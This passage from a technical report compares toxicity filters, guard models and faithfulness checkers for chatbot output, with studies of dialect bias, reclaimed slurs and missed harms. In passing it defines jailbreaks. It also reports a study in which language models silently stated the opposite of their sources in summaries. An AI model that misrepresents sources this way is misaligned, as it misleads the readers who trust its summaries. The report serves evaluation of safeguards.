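Part of the bias comes from how researchers collect tweets. They often search for words from a list of hate terms, some of which are everyday words in African-American English. Tweets in the dialect then make up too much of the training data, and too many of them are labeled toxic.

The raters are another source of bias. Sap and colleagues had crowd-workers rate 1,351 tweets under three sets of instructions. With no information about the author, raters said that 42.5% of the tweets in African-American English could offend someone. The figure was 33.1% when raters were told the dialect, and 30.1% when they were told to consider the author's likely race. Some raters may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the experiment may overstate how much the instructions changed their understanding of the tweets.

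About three-quarters of those raters were white, but hiring more Black raters may not solve the problem. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that a rater's own race made no difference to ratings of posts in African-American English, but raters who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call such posts toxic. Using expert raters may not be enough either. When Davidson and colleagues trained a classifier on labels by feminist and anti-racist activists, it called tweets in African-American English sexist almost twice as often as other tweets.

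Changing the training method can reduce false positives on African-American English. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) used adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to detect abuse while discouraging it from using signs of dialect. This substantially reduced the false positives and barely affected the detection of hate speech.

#### What happens in an output filter

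The studies above concern posts by people, but Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested a kind of output filter on text from GPT-2, an early language model. GPT-2 generated ten continuations of the first half of a tweet, and a classifier trained on Civil Comments picked the least toxic. They also tested three methods that change how the model generates text.

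Crowd-workers then compared the results with ordinary GPT-2 output, using 50 openings in each dialect. All four methods reduced toxicity but also made the writing worse, especially when the opening was in African-American English. The continuations were especially likely to change the subject. A filter of this kind probably rejects the continuations that match the user's dialect, so those that remain fit the opening less well.

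GPT-2 is far weaker than current models, and a modern chatbot mostly answers in standard English. Dialect errors are more likely when a user asks for dialogue, lyrics, or an answer in the user's own style. None of these studies tested toxic-bert, so we don't know how large its dialect error is. But the commercial audit by Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues still found dialect among the causes of false positives in 2024.

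### The same content in another language

In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) found that Perspective scored German text higher than the same text in English. They machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and scored both versions. The German score was typically 0.085 higher. For Italian tweets, the difference was close to zero.

Although the typical difference was only 0.085, a filter with a threshold of 0.7 would have removed about ten times as many tweets in German as in English translation.

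Translation can soften insults, so Nogara and colleagues also started from Italian tweets and translated them into German and English. German again scored higher, as it did in about 12,000 Wikipedia summaries. More than a tenth of the German scores clustered at a few exact values, which looks like a fault in the model rather than a result of how Germans write. Detoxify's multilingual model doesn't cover German, but these results show why a threshold chosen in English needs testing in every other language.

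Sabadin and colleagues found a similar problem when they used HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages to test an open toxicity classifier built on XLM-RoBERTa, as is Detoxify's multilingual model. The harmless sentences were difficult ones, such as counterspeech and negated hate, and the hateful ones expressed prejudice without slurs or swearing. The classifier's typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. The table shows the errors at a threshold of 0.5.

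| Language | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed |
|---|---|---|
| French | 41.9% | 54.3% |
| English | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Spanish | 55.7% | 29.3% |
| Portuguese | 57.8% | 24.6% |

In languages where the classifier flagged more harmless sentences, it generally missed fewer hateful ones, because the same threshold was strict in some languages and lenient in others. A separate threshold for each language would even this out, but the classifier would still be poor at this task, since its AUC was between 0.52 and 0.64 in every language, little better than chance.

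Larger guard models did better, but not in every language. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard averaged an AUC of 0.81 in nine of the languages, but reached only 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in Hindi written in Latin letters.

Small tests can make languages look unequal by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a filter had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and a developer tested 100 texts per language, the best and worst results would differ by 9.2 percentage points on average. The toxicity classifier's false positive rate varied by 22.6 points across languages, about twice what chance would produce in their test.

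### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a targeted group sometimes use a slur for themselves or each other as a sign of pride or closeness. Whether such a sentence is harmful depends heavily on who wrote it. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) turned 109 tweets by non-binary users into templates, filled them with eight LGBTQ+ slurs and asked six transgender and non-binary annotators to judge the results. The annotators called 15.5% of the texts harmful if a member of the group had written them, and 82.4% if an outsider had.

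Detoxify's precision was 0.04 on 464 texts that make the author's membership in the targeted group clear, for instance by saying "us", so about 24 of every 25 flags were wrong. Precision was this low partly because few of the texts were harmful. The reported precision and recall suggest that only about 15 were, and that Detoxify flagged roughly half of the harmless ones. Dorn and colleagues had also picked the original tweets because Detoxify scored them as highly toxic, so the test overstates how often it flags reclaimed slurs in general.

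#### How far community members agree

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (the slur for gay men) and the b-word ("bitch"). They recruited 21 people from the communities these words target.

The annotators often disagreed. On whether and how a slur was reclaimed, their Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.05 and 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One annotator recognised a reference to Beyoncé in a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment", while another thought the tweet was nonsense.

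#### Eight newer systems on the same posts

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) used these posts to test eight possible replacements for Perspective. Four were moderation systems: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard. The other four were general language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildLlama. The researchers converted each system's output into a verdict of "reclaimed" or "derogatory" and compared it with the annotators' majority vote.

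They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of posts on which the system and the community agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

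WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, and its labels matched the community's on only 37% of the posts. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so WildGuard must have labeled about 96% of all posts derogatory. Chance agreement would then be 0.96 × 0.41 + 0.04 × 0.59, or about 0.42, which gives a kappa of about −0.08.

Across all systems, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was highest for the b-word, which many people outside the original group now use casually. For the n-word, Llama 3.1 scored highest, at only 0.04, and the other systems scored near or below zero. The moderation systems did no better overall than the general models.

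These results are poor, but the test was harder than it looks. Members of the community disagreed with each other, which limits how well any system can match their majority vote. The annotators were told to assume the author belonged to the group, while the basic instructions to the general models said nothing about the author. WildGuard's developers built it to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, not to judge slurs. All eight systems are also well behind the best models of late 2026.

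#### Why a definition raised ShieldGemma's score

ShieldGemma reads a written policy and estimates the probability that a text violates it. Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation to the hate speech policy. ShieldGemma's F1 for finding reclaimed uses then rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the study.

The improvement came mainly from lower scores for both kinds of post.

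| Posts | Average change, reclaimed | Average change, derogatory |
|---|---|---|
| All three slurs | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| n-word | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| b-word | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Reclaimed posts fell further overall, which might suggest that ShieldGemma had learned to tell the uses apart a little, but the difference almost disappeared for the n-word and reversed for the b-word. F1 also tends to be higher for lenient classifiers here, because most of the posts were reclaimed. A program that called every post reclaimed would score 0.74 and let all the abuse through.

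Of the general models, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 did better with definitions in the prompt, while Llama 3.1 and WildLlama did worse. The models also repeated the definitions' wording in their explanations, whatever their verdict.

### Who is speaking when a chatbot uses a slur

When a social platform removes a post for containing a reclaimed slur, it often silences someone from the group its policy is meant to protect. The post alone may not reveal whether the user belongs to that group. Davidson and colleagues asked what a platform should do when a white user addresses the n-word to a Black user, and how much their relationship should matter. A classifier can't determine that relationship from text that doesn't mention it.

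Slurs are easier to judge in an output filter, because a language model belongs to no group and can reasonably be held to the standard for outsiders. Flags that would be mistakes on a social platform may be correct for a model's output. Chance and colleagues compared Perspective's scores for posts containing the n-word with the share of annotators who wanted each post reported. The average difference was 0.42 when the annotators imagined an author from the targeted group, but only 0.14 when they imagined an outsider.

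Annotators in the study by Dorn and colleagues were less likely to object when an outsider quoted a slur, discussed it, recalled an incident or answered someone else's abuse. A chatbot has good reasons to do all of these, for example when a user asks why some lesbians hold Dyke Marches. Some slurs also have harmless meanings. One post in the collection by Chance and colleagues used the f-slur in its British sense of a cigarette, and Perspective still gave it a high score.

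A strict filter is hardest to justify when the flagged words are the user's own. If a Black songwriter asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in a lyric, the answer has to repeat the songwriter's words, including any slurs. A developer could let the filter pass slurs that already appear in the user's text, but a hostile user could exploit this by supplying abusive text. Limiting the exception to tasks such as proofreading and translation would reduce that risk.

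This argument applies only to slurs. A filter that blocks "I saw his ass yesterday" from a line of dialogue protects nobody.

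## How much harm does the filter stop, and what does it miss?

A toxicity filter stops some abuse but also blocks some harmless text. The most direct measurement of how much abuse it stops comes from the AI laboratory DeepMind. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) filtered a language model's output with a BERT classifier and counted how much abuse still got through.

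### The DeepMind experiment

The language model had 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is tiny by today's standards, and nobody had trained it to refuse anything. The classifier closely resembled toxic-bert. It was a BERT model trained on Civil Comments, using the fraction of raters who called each comment toxic.

The model wrote a continuation of a given opening, and the filter accepted it if the classifier's score was below 0.01. Otherwise the model tried again, for up to four attempts in total. If all four failed, the filter returned the one with the lowest score.

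Welbl and colleagues tested output filtering on 100,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts. They collected 25 continuations per opening and counted how often at least one scored above 0.5 on Perspective. They used Perspective because the filter's own scores would look good after filtering even if it had let toxic text through.

They also tried removing every training document with a Perspective score above 0.05, which left only 22% of the documents. Another method they tried, PPLM, adjusts the model's internal numbers during generation to make the output less toxic.

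| Method | Toxic openings | Harmless openings | No opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Steering (PPLM) | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Filtered training data | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The output filter beat both alternatives, including the one that discarded most of the training data. These figures describe the worst of 25 attempts, so they are higher than the rate for single answers. If all toxic openings were equally risky, 0.87 would mean that about 8% of single continuations were toxic, and 0.31 would mean about 1.5%. Because openings differ in risk, the true averages are somewhat higher.

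Part of the remaining 0.31 probably comes from the limit of four attempts. If, for example, 90% of the model's continuations of an opening are toxic, all four attempts will be toxic 66% of the time (0.9^4), and the user will get the least toxic of them. Xu and colleagues, whose filter picked the best of ten continuations, similarly attributed its poor performance to GPT-2 rarely writing a harmless continuation of a toxic opening. A filter that blocks the answer avoids this problem, but the user then gets no answer.

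#### What people thought of the remaining text

Perspective makes mistakes, so Welbl and colleagues also had a pool of 49 annotators rate 300 continuations for each method. The human ratings and Perspective's scores fell roughly together, so the methods removed text that people find toxic. The annotators found the filtered text as grammatical and comprehensible as the unfiltered text.

After the strongest interventions, most of the continuations that Perspective still rated as likely toxic were false positives. A beer tasting note scored 0.90, and an advertisement for bass lessons scored 0.95. Several of these texts contain a word that begins with a slur, such as "spiciness" or "spiccato", which may explain their scores.

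Identity terms were common too. In the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay", compared with 4% for the ordinary model. One of the researchers read 50 such continuations and judged about a third harmless, a third toxic and a third unclear.

Once most of the real abuse is gone, false positives from the scoring classifier make up a larger share of the high scores. A developer who keeps tightening a filter until the scores reach zero may remove harmless text about gay people or beer. Welbl and colleagues doubted that lowering the scores further would make the output any less toxic to human readers.

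The experiment is weaker evidence about abuse that both the filter and Perspective miss. Both learned from online comments labeled under Jigsaw's definition, so a politely worded stereotype could pass the filter, get a low score from Perspective, and count as a success. The annotators could have noticed such stereotypes, but they saw only a few hundred texts per method.

### Effects on text about and by minority groups

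Welbl and colleagues also found that detoxifying a language model by filtering its training data made it worse at handling text about and by minority groups. They did not get this result from the output filter. They measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts each next token of a real text. Loss rose for every group, but more for text about actresses than about actors, and more for tweets in African-American English than in white-aligned English.

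The picture for the output filter looks much better. In a version that picks the best of four samples, loss rose by at most 0.09 to 0.13 per token, with little difference between groups. But Welbl and colleagues proved that this measure can hide almost any amount of bias. A text's total loss is the negative logarithm of its probability. If a filter accepts some kind of text with a probability of only ε, it adds at most −ln ε to that total, and a text of *n* tokens spreads the increase over all of them:

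increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) / n

Suppose a filter accepts text about actresses only once in 100 million attempts (ε = 10⁻⁸). The total loss on such a text rises by at most 18.4, or 0.18 per token if the text has 100 tokens, which is not far above the measured increases. The model would almost never mention an actress, but its average loss would barely rise. The small gaps are therefore no evidence that the filter was fair.

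Human ratings of the output are more informative, and those collected by Xu and colleagues showed a loss of quality, especially after openings in African-American English. The two studies may disagree about quality because Welbl's annotators judged each text on its own, while Xu's chose the better of two, which makes small differences easier to detect.

Xu and colleagues warn that speakers of the dialect may have to switch to standard English to get decent answers. They also mention Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam. Toxicity scores don't measure what users lose when their questions about Islam go unanswered.

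Automatic scores can also exaggerate differences between dialects. For the model with the most heavily filtered training data, Perspective flagged at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of openings in African-American English and 14% of those in white-aligned English. The annotators' average toxicity ratings were 0.02 and 0.04, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04, so there was no sign of a real difference.

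### Hate in polite or coded words

Some text meets Jigsaw's definition of toxicity without containing any of the words that usually signal it. The ToxiGen dataset consists largely of such text, and Perspective missed 75% of its toxic texts in the audit of commercial services. In one example, the speaker claims to be a tolerant person but adds, "when it comes to the trans community i have no tolerance."

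A biased classifier may catch some of these texts only because the name of the group raises the score. Correcting that bias can then reveal how little the rest of the sentence contributed to the score.

Filters also miss toxic text written in coded language. In *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used language models to pick out toxic phrases in posts about otome games, which are romance games aimed mainly at women, on the Chinese platform Weibo and on Reddit. Slang, abbreviations or substituted words appeared in 40% of the distinct toxic phrases on Weibo and 23% on Reddit. The true shares may be higher, since a language model can't pick out a code it doesn't recognise.

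toxic-bert is poorly equipped for this. An altered spelling breaks into different tokens from the original word, so much of what the model learned about that word no longer applies. New slang is harder still, because nobody used it in the training comments. Fortunately, a chatbot normally writes in standard spelling. The problem mostly arises when a user asks it to repeat or imitate coded text.

### Harm that isn't rude

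A text can also be dangerous without being toxic. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) describes a benchmark for systems that moderate language models. In one of its test cases, a user who hints at suicide asks how much medicine to take, and the model answers with doses. toxic-bert would probably score the answer near 0 because nothing in it is rude, and that score would be correct under toxic-bert's own definition of toxicity.

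Welbl and colleagues give two more examples, incorrect medical information and disinformation that misleads voters. Lowering the threshold won't help with any of these, because the classifier wasn't trained to detect them. The *BELLS-O* benchmark has eleven categories of harm, including weapons, cyberattacks, privacy and self-harm. Only one of them, hate speech, closely matches toxic-bert's labels.

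### Chatbot users don't write like commenters

A classifier trained on online comments may miss toxic text in conversations with an AI. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 messages that people had sent to Vicuna, an open chatbot, in March and April 2023. Four researchers labeled the messages and found about 7% of them toxic. Many of the toxic messages were phrased as ordinary questions or instructions, which is unusual in a comment section.

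| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 90.9% | 2.7% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 84.3% | 11.7% |
| RoBERTa trained on Jigsaw comments | 57.1% | 19.0% |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% |

The third row is the best available stand-in for toxic-bert because it uses a similar model trained on similar comments. It missed four in five toxic messages. Its recall was under 5% on jailbreaks, which are messages meant to trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules.

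The last row uses the same base model, and only the training data differs: half of ToxicChat, about 5,000 messages. Recall more than tripled, and precision also rose. So the small network could do the task, and the main problem was the comments it was originally trained on.

These labels describe what users wrote, whereas an output filter checks the chatbot's answers. A polite request for abuse can produce an openly abusive answer, which toxic-bert may well catch, so its recall on answers could be much higher than 19%. But if the answer is as polite as the request, the same weakness will remain.

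#### Would a lower threshold help?

A very low threshold catches more toxic messages. Before labeling, Lin and colleagues set aside messages that Perspective scored below about 0.04, treating them as almost certainly harmless. In a trial, this missed only 1 of 48 toxic messages, so scores below the 0.7 threshold still contained useful information. But roughly 40% of all messages scored above the lower cutoff and only 7% were toxic, so fewer than one in five flags would have been correct. That is acceptable when researchers read every flagged message, but too inaccurate for automatic blocking.

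*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for a BERT model trained as a safety classifier. At a threshold of 0.48, its precision was 93% and its recall 86%. Lowering the threshold to 0.13 raised recall to 100% but cut precision to 63%. If the test had 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts, which would fit these figures, the lower threshold caught the remaining 14 harmful texts but flagged 53 more harmless ones, raising the false positive rate from 6% to 59%.

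### How newer systems compare

For its study of otome games, Zhang and Shen's team labeled 4,308 posts by hand and tested seven detectors on them. The team gave the language models a definition of toxicity and five examples, and asked them for reasons. This table shows six of the detectors.

| Detector | Weibo precision | Weibo recall | Weibo F1 | Reddit precision | Reddit recall | Reddit F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
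| Perspective | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.08 |

DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini did far better than Perspective on both platforms, and both models are now well behind the best available. Perspective did worse even though the researchers chose its thresholds (0.28 for Weibo and 0.20 for Reddit) to maximise its F1 on these same posts. They also chose the language models' prompt by its results on the labeled posts, so neither set of figures comes from held-out data. The Reddit results are less reliable than the Weibo results, because the reported accuracies suggest that fewer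 than 100 of the Reddit posts were toxic.

Some language models detect toxicity poorly, so a developer has to test the particular model and prompt. GPT-4o missed 90% of the toxic posts on Reddit, while the smaller version missed 22%. A small DeepSeek model was worse than Perspective on both platforms.

Part of the advantage comes from being able to explain the task in a prompt. A developer can include the annotators' rule that profanity or strong dissatisfaction isn't toxic unless the post also attacks someone.

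A prompted language model can detect implied hate very well. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) asked several small models to classify 10,000 texts from ToxiGen. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct missed none of the toxic texts and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the harmless ones. The same model without instruction training also missed none, but it wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless texts. The perfect recall is somewhat suspect, because ToxiGen has been public since 2022 and the model may have seen it in training.

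A model that can recognise abuse can still produce it. When the same researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct continue prompts from ToxiGen, Perspective rated 39.5% of its outputs toxic. A separate check on the output can be worthwhile even when the language model could have classified the text correctly itself.

#### Guard models on dangerous answers

The *BELLS-O* benchmark covers 33 systems from 17 developers, including guard models and general language models prompted to act as moderators. Its test of output moderation has 1,000 harmful exchanges and 300 harmless ones. The following systems caught the most.

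| System | Kind | Harmful answers caught | False positive rate | Seconds per answer | Cost per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | General | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 | $0.014 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | Guard | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 | $0.086 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 | $0.950 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 | $0.107 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Guard | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 | $0.243 |

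The systems differ little in how much they catch, so a developer can choose by false positives, speed and cost. If 0.5% of answers were harmful, about 70% of gpt-oss-120b's flags would be correct, compared with about 7% of Ministral's. On content moderation, the typical guard model was about five times as fast as the typical general model. Some of that gap is network delay, because the general models mostly ran on remote servers, but guard models were still about three times as fast among systems reached over the internet.

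These false positive rates don't measure how often the filter wrongly flags identity terms or quoted abuse, because Waibl and colleagues deliberately left out borderline cases. The 300 harmless exchanges are also too few to distinguish a rate of 0% from one of 1%. The output test leaves out hate speech, so the benchmark mostly covers harms that toxic-bert wasn't built to detect.

#### Where Detoxify fits in

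*Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), a study of ways to make language models less toxic, compares Detoxify with another toxicity detector. The two ranked generated texts almost identically. The study's results are therefore less likely to depend on a quirk of Detoxify, but both detectors could still miss the same toxic texts.

No published test seems to compare toxic-bert with current guard models on the same chatbot answers, so its recall on such answers has to be inferred from similar classifiers, such as Perspective and the Jigsaw-trained RoBERTa. Results for both suggest that toxic-bert would catch open abuse but miss much of the other harmful content.

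### The case for keeping a small classifier

The small classifier's clearest advantage is speed. *RealGuard* (2026) reports average times of 29 milliseconds for a guard model with 1 billion parameters, 50 for one with 3 billion and 68 for one with 8 billion. Protect AI measured about 5 milliseconds for its toxicity classifier on a graphics processor. The comparison is rough because the hardware and texts differed. At these speeds, checking 20 sentences one after another would take 1.4 seconds with the largest guard model and 0.1 seconds with the classifier. The classifier also runs acceptably on an ordinary processor, unlike an 8-billion-parameter model.

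Cost is a weaker reason for choosing a filter than it used to be. At the prices in the table, Qwen3Guard would check a million answers for $86, or about $11 with batch processing. Few companies would choose a filter to save that much, though a volunteer project with no graphics processor might.

toxic-bert is also repeatable. It gives the same text the same score every time, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. As a downloaded model it also stays fixed, so a threshold chosen today is still valid next year if the chatbot's answers don't change, and it keeps users' conversations on the developer's own machines. However, downloadable guard models share the last two benefits, and Waibl and colleagues found little variation when they repeated their content moderation tests five times. The case against a remote service is therefore stronger than the case against a guard model.

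The older approach works reasonably well for plain abuse. On unfiltered output in the DeepMind experiment, the BERT classifier's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the human ratings, compared with 0.49 for Perspective. This agreement was far from perfect, but the filter built on the BERT classifier still removed most of the toxic output.

Another small classifier could replace toxic-bert. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of 0.3 billion parameters, about three times the size of toxic-bert, trained to judge safety in conversations with AI. Like BERT, it reads the whole text at once and produces scores instead of writing out a verdict. It averaged an F1 of 87.7 on harmful prompts, compared with 89.4 for the best of six much larger guard models, and responded up to 17 times as fast. The researchers all work for Fastino Labs, which developed the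 model, so an independent test would be welcome.

A developer could also retrain a small classifier on the application's own conversations. *LionGuard 2* (2025) notes that even compact guard models often need over a million labeled examples, which discourages people from adapting them to local needs. The ToxicChat result suggests that far fewer can help, since about 5,000 labeled messages raised RoBERTa's recall from 19% to 69%.

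## What does a faithfulness check test that a toxicity filter cannot?

A faithfulness check takes a model's output and the source it was meant to draw on, and estimates whether the source supports the output. A toxicity filter receives only the output, so no amount of retraining would let it detect that an apology in a polite summary was invented.

In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) call a claim faithful if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the given document. A claim is unfaithful if it contradicts or misinterprets the document, or if it can't be verified from the document. The same sentence can therefore be faithful to one source and unfaithful to another, while its toxicity score stays the same.

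### Faithful, true and inoffensive

Suppose a news article reports a speech in which a minister called asylum seekers vermin. Two opposition members walked out, and the minister has refused to apologise. The article also says that 4,000 people sought asylum in May, which is a misprint for 400. A summary of the article might contain any of the following sentences.

| Sentence in the summary | Faithful to the article? | True? | Free of abusive words? |
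|---|---|---|---|
| "The minister called asylum seekers vermin." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The minister apologised the next day." | No | No | Yes |
| "In May, 4,000 people sought asylum." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "In May, 400 people sought asylum." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Asylum seekers are vermin." | No | No | No |

The summary with the invented apology passes a toxicity filter, and the one that accurately reports the insult passes a faithfulness check. The summary that repeats the misprint passes both, since neither tool checks the article against the facts. A faithfulness check should reject a summary that gives the correct figure of 400, because it misreports what the article says.

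Language models do sometimes change a source's meaning without saying so. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in their central claim, and had 22 model versions summarise them. The claim matched the models' beliefs in one document of each pair and conflicted with them in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised 99% of the matching documents faithfully, but only 66.7% of the conflicting ones. Many of its failures were open refusals, which a reader would notice. By contrast, when one version of the open model Tulu 3 summarised conflicting documents on safety-related topics, 46.9% of its summaries stated the opposite of the source without any warning. The figure was 6.2% before DPO, a training stage in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

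These documents presented false or prejudiced claims as the findings of large studies, so the rates for ordinary news are probably lower. But the altered summaries were often more polite and more accurate than their sources, and a toxicity filter isn't designed to stop text like that.

### Checking a summary claim by claim

Most faithfulness checks estimate entailment, the relation in which one text, if true, makes another true. An entailment model reads a passage and a claim and returns three probabilities that add up to 1. They are for entailment (the passage supports the claim), contradiction (the passage conflicts with it) and neutral (the passage settles nothing either way). A typical check then works as follows:

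1. Split the output into claims that each make one statement.
2. Pair every claim *i* with every passage *j* of the source.
3. Estimate the entailment probability e_ij for each pair.
4. Give each claim its best score, s_i = max over j of e_ij.
5. Combine the claim scores into one number and compare it with a threshold.

Here is the procedure for a three-sentence summary of the article, with invented scores.

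| Claim | Best passage in the article | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The minister called asylum seekers vermin. | The minister's speech | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Two members left the chamber. | The walkout | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| The minister apologised the next day. | The refusal to apologise | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.90 |

The lowest claim score is 0.03, and the average is (0.97 + 0.92 + 0.03) / 3 = 0.64. With a threshold of 0.5, the summary fails if the check uses the lowest score and passes if it uses the average. At scores like these, the average stays above 0.5 until about half the claims are invented, so a long answer can pass with several invented claims.

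A summary is unfaithful by definition if even one sentence is unsupported, so it makes sense to use the lowest sentence score. But a long answer gives the checker more chances to be wrong, as also happens when a toxicity filter scores single sentences.

People seem to judge a summary more by its average sentence than by its worst. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five language models rate each sentence of summaries that people had already labeled as a whole. The human labels correlated better with the average rating than with the lowest for all five models on two datasets, and for three of the five on the other two. An annotator then reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries people had called faithful, and found 61 of them unfaithful. Developers often rank checkers by agreement with human labels like these, which can reward a checker for missing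 a single invented claim.

Some systems also handle uncertain sentences separately. *uMedSum* (Nagar, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for medical summaries with one threshold for accepting a sentence and another for rejecting it. If both were set at 0.8, the system would keep a sentence with an entailment score above 0.8 and delete one below 0.2. It splits sentences that score in between into smaller facts, scores those, and keeps only the supported ones.

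### Small checkers and language models as judges

Of these checkers, AlignScore is the most similar to toxic-bert. It builds on RoBERTa, has 355 million parameters, and was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven existing tasks. It returns a score for how well a source supports a claim, without an explanation. FactCG is slightly larger but was trained on only 52,000 examples, many of which require combining several facts.

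MiniCheck has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 35,000 examples written by a much larger language model. FaithLens has 8 billion parameters and explains each verdict, which helps a person find the error but takes extra time.

A developer can also use a general language model as the judge. NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Guardrails toolkit, gives a prompt for judging whether the evidence entails the answer, with only "yes" or "no" allowed as a reply. The toolkit converts the reply to a score and blocks the answer if the score is below 0.5. If the judge reaches its token limit before giving a verdict, the score is 0 and the toolkit blocks the answer. This can happen with models that reason at length, so setting the limit too low could block faithful answers.

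Si and colleagues compared the two approaches on twelve tasks. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for faithful claims and the F1 for unfaithful ones, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Checker | Average score | Score on its worst task | Cost of 1,200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 75.6 | 45.7 | Not given |
| FactCG | 78.2 | 68.1 | Not given |
| MiniCheck | 80.7 | 70.0 | Not given |
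| FaithLens | 86.4 | 79.0 | $0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 62.3 | $7.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 84.4 | 76.8 | $1.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 72.7 | $15.30 |

FaithLens matched GPT-5.2 at less than a hundredth of the cost, although its developers ran the test. Stronger judges than GPT-5.2 have appeared since. AlignScore's average is close to GPT-4o's, but it did worst on summaries of CNN news articles, so its average is a poor guide for a developer of a news summariser.

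Splitting claims into smaller facts changed the average scores by at most half a point. Splitting is mainly useful for showing which part of an answer lacks support.

Results from 2026 also show that judges differ. Zhang and colleagues compared their five models' verdicts with an annotator's on 492 sentences. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, while Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%.

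### HaluGate's two stages

vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes HaluGate, a checker from an open-source project for running language models. It is meant for chatbots that look up facts with a tool such as a database, and it treats the tool's result as the source.

In the first stage, a small classifier uses the user's question to predict whether the answer needs checking. An answer about Einstein's birth date does, but a poem doesn't. This stage takes about 12 milliseconds and keeps the system from flagging poems for unsupported claims.

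In the second stage, a detector reads the source, question and answer together and labels each token of the answer as supported or unsupported. It joins neighbouring unsupported tokens into phrases, and an entailment model compares each phrase with the source. In vLLM's example, the tool's output gives the Eiffel Tower's construction dates as 1887–1889 and its height as 330 metres, while the chatbot's answer gives 1950 and 500 metres. HaluGate marks both phrases as contradictions. It would label a phrase neutral if the source didn't mention that detail, and would drop the flag if the entailment model found support.

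The detector alone has an F1 of 59% for unsupported text. It misses nearly half of that text, and a third of its flags are wrong. The entailment model checks only the phrases the detector flags, so it can remove wrong flags but can't catch what the detector missed. Even if the entailment model made no mistakes, F1 would rise only to about 69%. vLLM reports no accuracy for the two models together.

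The full check typically adds 76 milliseconds. The detector slows down as the source grows, from about 125 milliseconds for 4,000 tokens to 365 for 16,000. A toxicity classifier avoids this slowdown because it ignores the source. vLLM's example configuration attaches a warning to an unsupported answer instead of blocking it. If no source is available, HaluGate labels a factual answer as unverified.

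### What the check gets wrong

#### Rejecting a fair paraphrase or inference

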